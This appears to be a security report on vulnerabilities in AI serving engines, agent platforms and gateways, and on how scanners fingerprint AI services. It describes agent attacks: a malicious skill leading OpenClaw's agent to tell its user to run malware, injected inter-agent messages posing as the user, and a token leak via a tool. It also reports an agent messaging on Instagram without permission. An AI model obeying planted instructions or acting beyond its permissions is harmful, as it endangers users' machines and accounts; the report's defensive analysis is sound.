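GitLab lists all Ollama versions before 0.17.1 as affected and 0.17.1 as the fix. AhnLab's *Ollama Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-7482)* also lists 0.17.1 as affected, yet recommends installing it. A scanner rule that copied AhnLab's version range would wrongly flag every server updated to 0.17.1.

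The flaw was also slow to become widely known. The official record, MITRE's *Ollama heap out-of-bounds read in GGUF tensor parsing leaks server process memory* (2026), dates the flaw's public disclosure to 25 February but did not itself appear until 4 May. The flaw drew wide attention on 10 May, when the security company Cyera named it "Bleeding Llama". Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama Exposes 300,000 AI Servers to Memory Leaks* puts the number of exposed servers above 300,000. That is far more than any survey in the previous section found, and it includes servers whose owners had already updated them.

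Memory errors recur in the code that engines use to exchange weights quickly. In November 2026, ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) recorded one in the component that llama.cpp uses to split a model across several machines.

### Administrative functions without protection

Serving engines usually offer their management functions over the web so that other programs can call them. For example, a team that keeps training a model may want to send new weights to a running server without restarting it. If the programmer leaves one of these functions outside the login check, a stranger can use it.

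CERT/CC's July note describes two such gaps in SGLang, which has an ordinary API key for callers and a separate administrator key. CVE-2026-15977 affects operators who set only the administrator key. On their servers, the function /server_info, which reports the server's settings, returned API keys and details of the server's encryption key file to anyone who called it. The returned keys presumably included the administrator key, since it was the only one in use.

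CVE-2026-15978 applies when the operator has not set a key. Two functions then let a stranger copy the entire model by making the server broadcast its weights through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs. For a company that trained its own model, the weights may be the most valuable thing on the machine.

Whether the SGLang problem is a flaw or a misconfiguration is debatable, as it is for an Ollama server without a login, from which a stranger can also copy models. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* classifies the SGLang problem as missing authentication for a critical function. This seems reasonable, because an operator who leaves a text service open doesn't obviously agree to give the model away. The CVE number also puts the problem in databases that scanners use.

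No patch existed when CERT/CC published its note, and its attempts to coordinate with the maintainers had failed. CERT/CC advised operators to keep the engine off untrusted networks and disable functions they don't use. The records for both flaws, including INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15977* (2026), list all versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. Without a patch, 0.5.15 can't be the last version before a fix, so a scanner rule that applies this range literally would treat 0.5.16 as unaffected without evidence.

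SGLang v1.0, released on 4 December 2026 (LMSYS, *Announcing SGLang v1.0*, 2026), improved security by requiring the administrator key for administrative functions, according to PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a summary by the Korean PyTorch community. Operators who upgrade should also set the ordinary key, since the leak occurred when only the administrator key was set. They may also need a separate proxy, because the release replaces SGLang's gateway with a new router that can't encrypt traffic, limit request rates or check callers' keys.

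### Servers that fetch addresses for strangers

Many models now accept images, audio and video, and callers can often send a web address for the engine to download from instead of sending the file. This can allow server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which a caller supplies an address that the server can reach but the caller can't, such as an internal database or the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. A firewall doesn't help, because the request comes from a machine behind it. Some download code also accepts addresses that point to files on the server's disk.

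CVE-2026-15974, also in CERT/CC's July note, is a flaw of this kind. SGLang did not check the image addresses that callers sent to a chat function in its image- and video-generation component, so callers could read local files and reach internal services.

vLLM had a similar flaw, which NixOS's *CVE-2026-73560* traces to image- and audio-loading code for one family of models, MiMo-V2-Omni. It is easy to see how this happens. An engine that supports hundreds of models collects loading code from many contributors, and a check in the main download function is no use if the code for one model doesn't call it. LMDeploy, another serving engine, had its own SSRF flaw, CVE-2026-33626.

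To fix this flaw, the server must look up where each address leads, refuse private and local destinations, and repeat the check after every redirect. SGLang's developers have written such a block, but PyTorchKR reports that it missed the v1.0.0 release and is only in the development version. Until a later release includes it, operators can limit the server's outgoing connections to the sites it needs.

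### Requests that exhaust the machine

An attacker can also make the server run out of memory or processing time. All web services face this risk, but it is greater for AI engines because even a legitimate request takes a lot of computation, and heavy legitimate use is hard to distinguish automatically from an attack. The flaws arise where a small request can trigger an enormous amount of work.

A plain image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels can fit in a compressed file of under ten megabytes, yet takes up about 7.5 gigabytes once decoded. Python's imaging library guards against this by limiting the number of pixels. In vLLM, the code that prepares images for Nemotron-VL, a family of NVIDIA models, changed that limit when it started. The whole process shares the limit, so the change also affected code unrelated to Nemotron. Ferris reports that a caller without credentials could then exhaust the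 server's memory. The flaw is CVE-2026-116177, with a score of 7.5.

The flaw affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x and is fixed in 0.25.0. Since the faulty code belongs to Nemotron-VL, a server that has never loaded one of those models is probably safe, though a version check would still flag it. Ferris wrote on 26 October that vLLM had patched the flaw that week. The fix must be older, because INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026), a notice from 13 August about a different vLLM flaw, already mentions version 0.26.0. Operators who kept up with releases over the summer were therefore protected before they were told about the flaw.

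The flaw in that August notice is that vLLM accepted any number of prompts in one request and created a separate job for each. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) describes another flaw, in versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0. vLLM limited audio files to 25 megabytes, but read the whole upload into memory before checking its size.

The programmer can fix each of these flaws by enforcing a limit before the resource-intensive step. A proxy that rejects large uploads is only a partial substitute. It would stop the oversized audio file, but not the huge image, which arrives as a small file, or the thousands of short prompts, which fit in a small request.

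A score of 7.5 may understate the harm from such an attack. Ferris points out that GPU servers are expensive to restart and often run jobs that can't resume where they stopped. But the attacker learns nothing and gains no control, so it makes sense for a team that can't patch everything at once to start with the flaws that allow code execution.

### What an attacker must reach and what a scanner can see

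How much a scanner can confirm from outside depends on the flaw. It can check for a leaked key by reading one reply, but confirming a memory-exhaustion flaw could crash the server, so it has to rely on the software version instead. The last column assumes that the owner has permitted the test.

| Class | Case | What the attacker must reach | Fix | What a remote scanner can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
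| Unsafe deserialization | TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | The port that worker processes use | 0.18.2 | An open ZeroMQ port, but not how the program reads messages |
| Code in model files | SGLang, CVE-2026-5760 | An operator who loads the attacker's file | 0.5.11 | Only the version |
| Memory error (overflow) | vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | The web interface of a server with a video model | 0.14.1 | The address in an error message; for the overflow, only the version |
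| Memory error (out-of-bounds read) | Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | The functions that create and upload models | 0.17.1 | The version, and whether the port is open |
| Unprotected administration | SGLang, CVE-2026-15977 | The settings report, when only the administrator key is set | None at disclosure; set both keys | The flaw itself, from the keys in the reply |
| Unprotected administration | SGLang, CVE-2026-15978 | The weight-transfer functions, when no key is set | None at disclosure; v1.0.0 requires a key for administrative functions | Whether the functions respond without a key |
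| Server-side request forgery | SGLang, CVE-2026-15974 | A chat function that accepts image addresses | Written, but not in v1.0.0 | That the server fetches a test address; whether it also fetches private ones takes a further test |
| Resource exhaustion | vLLM, CVE-2026-116177 | The web interface, probably only with a Nemotron-VL model | 0.25.0 | Only the version, since a real test could crash the server |

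## Which software flaws recur in agent platforms?

Agent platforms often run system commands as an ordinary feature and hold the passwords for other services, so many of their flaws concern who can use a feature rather than whether the feature should exist. By contrast, a serving engine only needs to run a model, so callers clearly should not be able to run system commands on it.

Deciding who can use a feature is hard because instructions reach the platform by many routes. OpenClaw takes messages from 15 chat services, and its agents can also message each other. For each instruction, the platform has to identify the sender and check whether that sender is allowed to request the action.

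### Where OpenClaw's flaws are

OpenClaw has an unusually large record of reported flaws. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) classified 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the program where the faulty operation takes place. They also identified the stages of an attack at which each part is useful to an intruder.

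A message to OpenClaw first reaches an adapter for the chat service it came from. The adapter checks the sender and passes the message to OpenClaw's gateway, which is a central message hub, not an AI gateway such as LiteLLM. The model then selects which tools to use. Before a command runs, a process on the user's machine checks it against a list of approved commands.

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Share in February (190 advisories) | Advisories by 15 April | Share in April |
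|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks connections and passes messages between the other parts | 21.1% | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel inputs | Receive messages from chat services | 18.4% | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 24.2% | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's requests to use tools | 21.1% | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Keeps the agent apart from the rest of the machine | 8.9% | 39 | 8.3% |
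| Plugins and skills | Add instructions and abilities written by others | 3.7% | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | Holds the text that the model reads | 2.6% | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | | 0% | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway has the most advisories and the most serious ones, with 54 of the 121 rated high or critical. The other parts rely on it to decide whom to trust, so an intruder who controls it can reach all of them.

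Attackers can also combine flaws in the gateway. One of the agent's tools accepted any address as the gateway's location and sent the gateway's access token there. Anyone who obtained the token could change the list of approved commands. The advisories rate these flaws moderate or high individually, but together they let an attacker run any command on the user's machine. The paper calls this attack "unauthenticated", although the attacker still needs to influence how the agent uses the tool. The fixes restrict the tool to known gateway addresses and stop remote callers from editing the list.

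Many of the tool-dispatch flaws also occur in other web software. Of the 40 the researchers had collected by February, 8 let a file path escape its permitted folder. In another 7, OpenClaw's block on internal network addresses missed some, and in 7 more, it checked a size limit only after allocating memory. Serving engines have the same problems with internal addresses and late size checks.

The container flaws show that a platform can itself create a misconfiguration. OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker without checking them, so anyone who could influence those settings could give the agent access to Docker's controls and, through them, the whole machine. The fix, which added 691 lines of code and removed 6, rejects a list of sensitive folders. Like SGLang's pickle filter, it protects only against what is on the list.

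### Checking a name that the sender can change

An OpenClaw operator can list the people whose messages the agent should accept. Several chat adapters checked senders against this list by either their permanent account ID or their account name. Users can typically change their names, so an attacker could get messages accepted by choosing a name that matched an entry on the list.

On Nextcloud Talk, for example, if an operator listed the permanent ID "alice", any other user could also pass the check by changing their display name to "alice". Telegram usernames are unique, but a user can give one up and somebody else can claim it. If an operator had listed a colleague by that username, its new owner would then pass the check.

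OpenClaw's developers had treated the Telegram behaviour as a feature and written a test to confirm that it worked. The fix requires the numeric ID and reverses the test. It includes a repair tool that looks up the ID for each username already on an operator's list, so that the update doesn't lock out legitimate users.

Suwansathit and colleagues found this mistake in 13 of the 35 channel advisories they had by February. In another 10, the adapter failed to verify that a message really came from the chat service. The other 12 involved leaked credentials or unsafe content. The paper's overview gives changeable identity fields as the single recurring cause of the channel flaws, but its detailed count attributes just over a third to them.

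The researchers blame the repetition on developers building each adapter separately, with no shared identity check. They argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13 cases. This is plausible, since the Nextcloud and Telegram fixes mainly removed a comparison that should not have been there. However, a mistake in a shared function would affect every chat service at once.

OpenClaw also stored messages between agents as if a user had typed them. An attacker who influenced one agent could therefore give other agents instructions that appeared to come from their user. The fix labels such messages with their origin.

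### Judging a command by its text

OpenClaw's command filter lets an operator approve some commands in advance and requires approval for the rest. It classifies each command by its text, which then goes to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell splits and expands the text by its own rules, and some programs can start other programs. The filter can therefore allow a command that does something the operator never approved.

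Between 22 and 24 February, OpenClaw's developers fixed three gaps of this kind as separate bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that all three have the same cause, and that adding more forbidden patterns won't remove it. They suggest that the filter work out how the shell will interpret a command and refuse anything unclear.

Alternatively, OpenClaw could start an approved program directly, without a shell, and pass each argument as a separate value. This seems more reliable because the same text would no longer have two interpretations. The standard fix for SQL injection follows the same principle. Users would lose the convenience of combining several programs in one approved shell command.

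Even a perfect filter would not have stopped one attack in the study. Someone published a skill, a set of instructions that adds an ability to the agent, and claimed it provided Yahoo Finance data. The skill led the agent to tell its user to download and run a malicious program. Because the user ran the program outside OpenClaw, the command never went through the filter.

### What users and developers report

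Advisories leave out many problems that people encounter when using a platform. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked for such problems in 162 Reddit posts and 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository. They labelled each report with types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Some reports received several labels, so the 342 reports have 521 labels in total.

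Access control was the largest group, with 184 labels (35.3%), followed by exposure of sensitive data with 96 (18.4%), injection with 87 (16.7%) and unsafe execution with 61 (11.7%). In one access control report, a user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram complained that it started sending messages on Instagram without permission.

The 35.3% is a share of labels, not of confirmed flaws. Some reports describe misconfigurations, such as a gateway left open to the internet, and the researchers did not test whether the reported problems were exploitable. Two people reviewed every item and agreed exactly on 96.6%, so the labelling was consistent, but the reports themselves could still be inaccurate.

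The study may also have missed many relevant posts. Two language models narrowed more than 25,000 Reddit posts to 1,218 candidates, which people then read. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, the study would have missed about 360 relevant posts among the roughly 24,000 rejected, more than twice as many as it found.

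The percentages in the two OpenClaw studies are not directly comparable because one sorts flaws by location and the other by type. A gateway flaw could be an access-control problem, an injection or a leak. Still, both studies attribute many of the flaws to poor checks on who may do what.

Reddit users most often recommended limiting the agent's access, in 27% of the 543 suggestions the researchers collected. One user advised giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only propose changes to code. Such limits help even against unknown flaws. Akhond and colleagues argue that platforms should build them in instead of leaving users to add them.

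### Visual builders and workflow tools

Flowise and n8n, like Langflow, let people build agents or automated workflows from blocks on a screen. Some blocks contain code that users write, so these platforms have to control who can submit code and what that code can access.

Langflow has a function that checks a user's Python code for errors. Before version 1.3.0, this check executed parts of the code and did not require a login. This flaw, CVE-2025-3248, has an official severity score of 9.8. The fix requires a login, so people with accounts can still run code, as Langflow intends. CVE-2026-0768, the Langflow flaw that attackers were exploiting in September 2026, also let people run Python code without logging in.

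CVE-2025-59528 is a flaw in the Flowise block that connects an agent to an MCP server. Users enter connection settings there, which Flowise should treat as data. According to the project's advisory, it instead ran them as JavaScript with the full privileges of the server process. Version 3.0.6 fixes the flaw.

In n8n, users write short expressions to calculate values, for example to take a customer's name from an earlier step. n8n is supposed to isolate these expressions from the rest of the server. According to the advisory for CVE-2025-68613, the isolation was inadequate, so a logged-in user could run code with n8n's privileges. The fixed versions are 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0. For operators who can't update at once, n8n recommends letting only fully trusted people create and edit workflows.

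All three programs ran text from a user as code with the server's privileges. Requiring a login greatly reduces the risk in Langflow, but would not have prevented the n8n flaw, which only people with accounts can exploit. The urgency of that flaw depends largely on how many people have accounts and how far the operator trusts them. A scanner can recognise all three flaws from the version number, but can't learn either of those things from it.

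### Missing permission checks in LiteLLM

On 13 October 2026, the security company Check Point published details of two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway. One of them, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check. The function that changes the gateway's settings did not check whether the caller was an administrator. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that even a user with read-only access could use this function to read files on the server, replace the administrator's login details or make the gateway run outside code.

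CVE-2026-59823 was a server-side request forgery flaw. It let an attacker redirect the gateway's requests intended for model providers to the attacker's server and collect the keys sent with them.

LiteLLM (2026) disclosed the missing permission check in April, so operators who first heard of it in October were months behind. According to Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*, decoy servers received about 1,000 requests to the affected function between February and June, though some of these may only have been checks for whether the function existed.

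Sources differ on which version of LiteLLM fixes CVE-2026-35029. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, gives 1.83.9 for both this flaw and CVE-2026-59823. *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives 1.83.0 for CVE-2026-35029. Both can be right if the developers fixed the two flaws at different times. In that case, an operator who had installed 1.83.7 to fix the earlier SQL injection would have been safe from CVE-2026-35029 but not from CVE-2026-59823. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, had recommended 1.83.10 for the SQL injection, and that version fixes all three flaws.

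A version check also can't show whether a gateway's permissions work as intended. Palmer reports that Check Point advises organisations to confirm that limited roles really do restrict users. A tester can check this by logging in with a limited account and trying functions it should not have access to.

Other researchers have found similar problems in LiteLLM:

- **Becoming an administrator.** Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a set of three flaws that took an ordinary user to administrator rights and then to running code.
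- **Trusting the caller's text.** OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) covers CVE-2026-49468, in which LiteLLM worked out which function a caller wanted from an address that the caller could partly control. Under some conditions, a stranger could reach management functions without logging in. The mistake resembles OpenClaw's reliance on display names.
- **Accepting any token.** Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that LiteLLM's MCP function could open a valid session for a caller with a made-up token. Another flaw let a logged-in user run commands as root through custom guardrails, which are pieces of code that check prompts and replies.

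The most recent flaw, CVE-2026-145672, lets a stranger read files on the server. OffSeq's 6 December notice lists fixes in versions 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5.

Installing the newest version is not always safe either. On 21 October, LiteLLM's release system published a compromised version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that ended up in a public code repository in May. Since 1.107.0 is higher than all the fixed versions above, a scanner would report none of these flaws in it. The scanner needs a separate rule for that version to detect the compromise.

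### Does the OpenClaw pattern apply to other platforms?

OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026, before it had a mature process for handling vulnerability reports. This attracted many security researchers at once, and the first 73 advisories came from one coordinated audit. The 470 advisories in eleven weeks may mean that OpenClaw was unusually insecure, that people searched it unusually hard, or both. A competing platform with five advisories could have as many flaws that nobody has looked for.

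These proportions are unlikely to carry over to other platforms, since they changed even within OpenClaw. The command filter had the largest share of advisories in February but only the third largest in April. OpenClaw's many channel flaws also reflect its 15 chat adapters, so a platform that people use only through a web page would probably have far fewer. Akhond and colleagues limit their findings to OpenClaw and warn that public posts may overrepresent visible failures and leave out what happens inside companies.

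The same underlying mistakes appear in software other than OpenClaw. LiteLLM has also failed to check users' permissions and has trusted information that a caller could change. Langflow, Flowise and n8n have all failed to control code that users supplied. These are prominent cases rather than a random sample, so researchers would have to audit several platforms with the same methods and effort to learn how common the mistakes are. Until then, the OpenClaw findings are more useful for choosing what to test on another platform than for estimating how many flaws it has.

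## How does a scanner work out what software is running?

Before a scanner can check a program for flaws, it has to identify the program from the server's replies. If it misidentifies the program, every later check is wrong too.

### Finding services and sending probes

The operator first gives the scanner a list of targets. According to *A.I.G*, Tencent's user guide for AI-Infra-Guard, the scanner accepts a single web address, a range, or a block such as 192.168.1.0/24, which covers 256 addresses. The guide also includes a warning that AI-Infra-Guard has no login, so installing it on a public network creates an open server.

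AI-Infra-Guard can then run nmap, a widely used port scanner, to see which of the ports commonly used by AI software are open. Some machines accept connections on ports where nothing is running. In *Fingerprint-Driven Automation*, Wang and Li (2026) suspect this whenever more than 30 ports are open.

Next, the scanner requests the pages that its fingerprint rules refer to. Many rules need only the front page, which AI-Infra-Guard fetches once and tests against all of them. Each additional path requires another request. The scanner accepts self-signed certificates, which are common on AI servers, and limits its speed to avoid overloading the network.

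These probes should not change anything on the server. Praetorian's *Julius v0.2.0* explains that Julius, the security company's tool for identifying AI services, sends standard requests to known paths and submits no prompts. Praetorian calls this "passive fingerprinting", but the requests reach the server and can appear in its logs. Looking up an address in an existing index such as Shodan is more strictly passive, because it sends nothing to the server.

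A harmless request sent to identify software can return secrets. Julius recognises SGLang by requesting /server_info, the endpoint that returned API keys to strangers in CVE-2026-15977. On an affected server, Julius would receive the server's API keys, so the operator has to protect any replies the scanner stores.

### The AI-Infra-Guard fingerprint language

AI-Infra-Guard has 107 fingerprint rules, written in a small language that Yang and colleagues designed for them. Each comparison in a rule consists of a field, an operator and a quoted value.

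| Part | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Field | `body` | The content of the reply, such as a page's HTML |
| Field | `header` | The lines of information that the server sends ahead of the content |
| Field | `icon` | A number computed from the site's icon |
| Field | `hash` | A digest, which is a short value computed from the reply |
| Operator | `=` | The field contains the value |
| Operator | `==` | The field equals the value exactly |
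| Operator | `!=` | The field does not contain the value |
| Operator | `~=` | The field matches a regular expression, a pattern that describes text |

Rule writers can join comparisons with `&&` (both must be true) or `||` (at least one must be true), and group them with brackets. Comparisons ignore capitalization.

The operator `=` means "contains" and `!=` means "does not contain", which is easy to misread. For example, `body!="Dify"` is false for any page that mentions Dify anywhere. An early edition of the project's documentation, *AI Infra Guard*, described `!=` as "not equal", which could mislead rule writers. Most rules use `=` because regular expressions take longer to evaluate.

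The rule for Dify's console is:

`body="<title>Dify</title>" || icon="97378986"`

When the engine loads this rule, a lexer splits it into seven pieces: two fields, two operators, two values and the connective. A parser then arranges the pieces into a tree, with `||` at the top and one comparison on each side. For each reply, an evaluator tests the left comparison first. If it is true, the evaluator skips the right one, since the result can no longer change. With `&&`, it would skip the right one if the left one were false.

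### Testing the Dify rule on three replies

Suppose the scanner receives these three invented replies:

| Reply | Title comparison | Icon comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard Dify installation | True | Skipped | Correct match |
| A Dify installation that a company has retitled "Acme Assistant", with the original icon | False | True | Correct match |
| A plain-text tutorial that quotes Dify's title tag | True | Skipped | False positive |

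The third error requires the exact characters `<title>Dify</title>`. A web page that displays them would not usually trigger it, because a visible angle bracket is normally written in HTML as a code such as `&lt;`. A text file, a script or a hidden comment can contain the characters as they are.

Mistaking the tutorial for Dify could fill a report with false alarms. The tutorial is a text file with no Dify version, but AI-Infra-Guard can report advisories without one, so it would list every Dify flaw in its database.

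Replacing `||` with `&&` would remove the false positive, but the scanner would then miss the retitled installation. A better rule would accept the title only on an HTML page:

`(body="<title>Dify</title>" && header="text/html") || icon="97378986"`

This version handles all three replies correctly. It would still misidentify an HTML page with the title tag in a script, and it would miss the software if a company had changed both the title and the icon.

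### Identifying a program by its icon

The icon in the Dify rule is a favicon, the small picture that browsers show on a tab. Most operators don't change it after installing a program. Bishop Fox's *On Favicons* adds that icons are often reachable even when the rest of a site is behind a company login, because many organisations don't require a login for static files such as images.

Shodan's *Deep Dive* describes how Shodan, which developed the technique, turns an icon into a number that people can search for:

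1. Fetch the icon from /favicon.ico or from the address that the page's HTML gives.
2. Convert the image file to text with base64, an encoding that uses only ordinary characters.
3. Run the text through MurmurHash3, a fast function that turns it into a 32-bit number.

Other tools have to copy the base64 layout exactly, including the line breaks, or they get a different number for the same icon. AI-Infra-Guard uses the same layout as the search engine FOFA, so its rule writers can take numbers straight from FOFA.

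Shodan gives GitLab, a platform for storing code, as an example. A search for the number of gitlab.com's icon found 29,558 servers. GitLab's marketing site, about.gitlab.com, has an icon with a different number, so a rule writer should take the icon from a running copy of the program instead of from the company's website.

Accidental matches between different icons are rare. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so even among the three million icons in Bishop Fox's dataset, the chance that any unrelated one matches a given rule is below 0.1%. Shared icons are a bigger problem, because some programs use a stock logo and anyone can copy another program's icon. Moore (2024) also suggests confusing scanners by making an icon whose number matches that of something obscure.

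Many fingerprints are public, so decoy servers can imitate them. metrictower's *funnypot-core* takes a published rule for the Nuclei scanner and generates a fake reply that satisfies it. Bishop Fox looks for decoys by comparing the pages of servers that share an icon. In one case, nearly all the sampled servers showed the same page from Confluence, a document-sharing program, so the icon probably belonged to Confluence. In another, 100 servers had 100 different pages, including a Ray dashboard and login pages for two unrelated brands of network equipment, which is too varied a set to come from one real product.

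### Reading the version

Once a fingerprint matches, AI-Infra-Guard requests the version from a path listed in the rule and extracts the number with a regular expression. Waiting for a match saves requests, since the scanner doesn't check for an Ollama version on a Dify server. If a server rejects the version request, the scanner can identify the software but not its version.

MLflow, a program for tracking machine-learning experiments, has its version inside a JavaScript file whose address the scanner can learn only from the front page. The scanner has to fetch the front page, extract the address, fetch the file, and then search for the version near a particular marker. AI-Infra-Guard's rule format allows only a single request to a path known in advance, so its developers wrote a function in the Go programming language for MLflow instead.

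Program code can handle any sequence of steps, but it is harder to maintain because every change to the MLflow function requires a new build of the scanner. Code can also do anything its author wants, so reviewers have to check it more carefully than they would a list of comparisons.

### How Nuclei and Julius differ

AI-Infra-Guard needs code to handle MLflow because its rule format is limited, but other declarative formats can do more. Rules in Nuclei, a general-purpose scanner from ProjectDiscovery, are called templates. *Nuclei Template Structure* explains that a template can contain several requests, matchers that test the replies, and extractors that retrieve data from them. *Template structure*, another guide to the format, lists variables and optional logic for controlling the order of steps. A template could therefore extract the JavaScript file's address from MLflow's front page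 and use it in the next request.

Nuclei templates can also test for flaws. *How to Write Unique Matchers in Nuclei Templates* (Singh, 2025) gives an example for ZenML, a tool for building machine-learning workflows. The template recognises ZenML from two field names in the reply and checks in the same step whether the version has a particular login flaw. AI-Infra-Guard would split this into a fingerprint and a vulnerability rule, so developers can reuse one fingerprint for every ZenML flaw. Each Nuclei template works on its own but repeats the identification.

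According to Praetorian's *Introducing Julius*, Julius identifies the AI service at an address that another tool has found, but does not scan ports or look for vulnerabilities. Its rules, called probes, can also retrieve the list of models on the server.

Many AI programs imitate OpenAI's interface, so one server can match several probes. Julius gives each probe a specificity score from 1 to 100 and lists the most specific match first. For example, a LiteLLM gateway matches both the "LiteLLM" probe (85) and the "OpenAI-compatible" probe (30), so Julius lists LiteLLM first.

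| | AI-Infra-Guard fingerprint | Nuclei template | Julius probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can test | Content, headers, icon number, digest | Words and patterns in replies, status codes, response times, versions | Status code, content type, text in the content or headers |
| Several requests | One to identify the program, one for the version | Yes, and later ones can use earlier replies | Yes, to fixed paths |
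| Telling similar programs apart | Exclude text with `!=` | Combine or exclude conditions | Specificity scores and excluded text |
| Main use | Finding AI programs and looking up their known flaws | Testing for a particular program, flaw or misconfiguration | Naming an AI service |

Julius has no icon test, so it can't express the second half of the Dify rule. AI-Infra-Guard's language has no field for status codes, although these are rarely useful on their own.

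### Strong and weak signals

A signal is strong if few other programs would produce it. Default ports are weak signals, because many programs share them and operators can change them. Praetorian's *Julius* lists 3000 as the default port for nine programs and 8000 for six, including vLLM. It lists 1337 for Jan, but Hou and colleagues looked for Jan on port 3000, so their count of Jan servers is more likely to have included many unrelated websites.

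Status codes can mislead because some sites return 200, the code for success, even for pages that don't exist. Wang and Li's tool catches this by comparing each reply with typical error pages. Bishop Fox's tool requests a made-up path and checks the reply, which also reveals hosting companies' placeholder pages.

The Server header, which is supposed to name the web server software, often describes whatever is in front of the AI program, such as a proxy or a content delivery network, which serves copies of a site from many locations. Even without either, the header may name only a component that many Python programs use, such as uvicorn.

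The strongest signals are usually names that developers invented for their own program. SGLang's settings report includes a field called mem_fraction_static, and the health check of RAGFlow, a program for searching company documents, includes one called doc_engine. RAGFlow returns that field even when part of the program has failed and the status code is 500, so a rule that also required a 200 would miss RAGFlow in that state.

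Singh recommends starting with a sign that is unique to the product and using status codes or content types only as supporting evidence. Words such as "admin" and "login" are too common to identify a product.

### Narrow and broad fingerprints

A broader fingerprint matches more versions of a program but also more unrelated programs. Hou and colleagues counted 4,526 services by looking for FastAPI in the page title. FastAPI is a general framework for writing web services in Python, and many programs that use it have nothing to do with AI. Julius's probe for the serving engine DeepSpeed-MII had a similar problem because it included a health check that matched every FastAPI program.

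Praetorian's *Julius* (2026) changelog, dated 24 March, reports that tests on live servers uncovered 14 detection bugs. Some probes were too broad. The Ollama probe also matched SGLang and KoboldCpp, another engine, because both can imitate Ollama's interface. Praetorian fixed this by making the probe check for a field called "families" in the server's list of models.

That fix may have made the probe too narrow. The field describes individual models, so the response from a server with no models, like most of those in the Talos survey, would not include it. The probe would need another signal, such as Ollama's "Ollama is running" message, to recognise such a server.

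Other probes had failed because the software changed. Newer versions of Dify build their page with JavaScript after it loads, and Julius missed them until Praetorian added a check for other attributes in the HTML. Flowise had changed its page title. Five probes had header rules that never worked over HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's protocol, probably because it sends header names in lowercase. AI-Infra-Guard ignores case when it compares headers.

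Praetorian says it tests every probe against other AI services to confirm "zero false positives". The bugs show why such a result applies only to the programs and versions tested.

A broad fingerprint suits a first inventory, where a person will check each result. A narrow one is better when the scanner then reports flaws automatically, because one misidentified program can produce dozens of false alarms. Rule writers can get some of the benefits of both by joining several narrow signals with `||`, as in the Dify rule.

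### Identifying an engine from the model's answers

All of these methods fail if a proxy forwards only chat requests and removes identifying headers. The model's answers still get through, and they contain traces of the software and hardware that produced them. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different serving engines and GPUs do their calculations in different orders. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, the rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

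In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked the same model on two systems whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The model gave "Yes" a probability of 38% on SGLang with an NVIDIA A100 GPU and 56% on TensorRT-LLM with an H100.

The researchers built 30 systems by combining four engines, three GPUs and six attention backends, which carry out a central calculation in language models. They ran three modestly sized models on each system. Their prompts asked the model to recall a rare string of characters, answer yes or no, find a number in a long text, or repeat a sentence 100 times. Each type of prompt exercises a different stage of the engine's work. They converted the answers into numbers and trained a classifier to recognise each component.

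The results depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word.

| Component | Accuracy from guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

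The test that produced a perfect score at temperature zero was easy, because the classifier had already seen answers from the same 30 systems. A more realistic test changed how many requests the server processed at once, and the classifier still identified the engine with 90% to 99% accuracy. But when the researchers trained the classifier at one nonzero temperature and tested it at another, accuracy for the engine fell to between 38% and 49%.

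The method also needs far more preparation than a fingerprint rule. The tester must know which model and system prompt the server uses, and must have built similar systems for comparison. *LLMmap* (2025) could help identify the model, since it distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight queries. The method itself needed at least 113 prompts to identify every component at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, accuracy levelled off only after each prompt was repeated 10 to 20 times, which means more than 1,100 requests. An operator can hinder this by limiting requests per client.

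The most practical use may be checking a hosting company's claims about its hardware. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier method for this, which told GPUs apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy but needed access to the model's internals. The method from Wimbauer and colleagues needs only the text of the model's answers.

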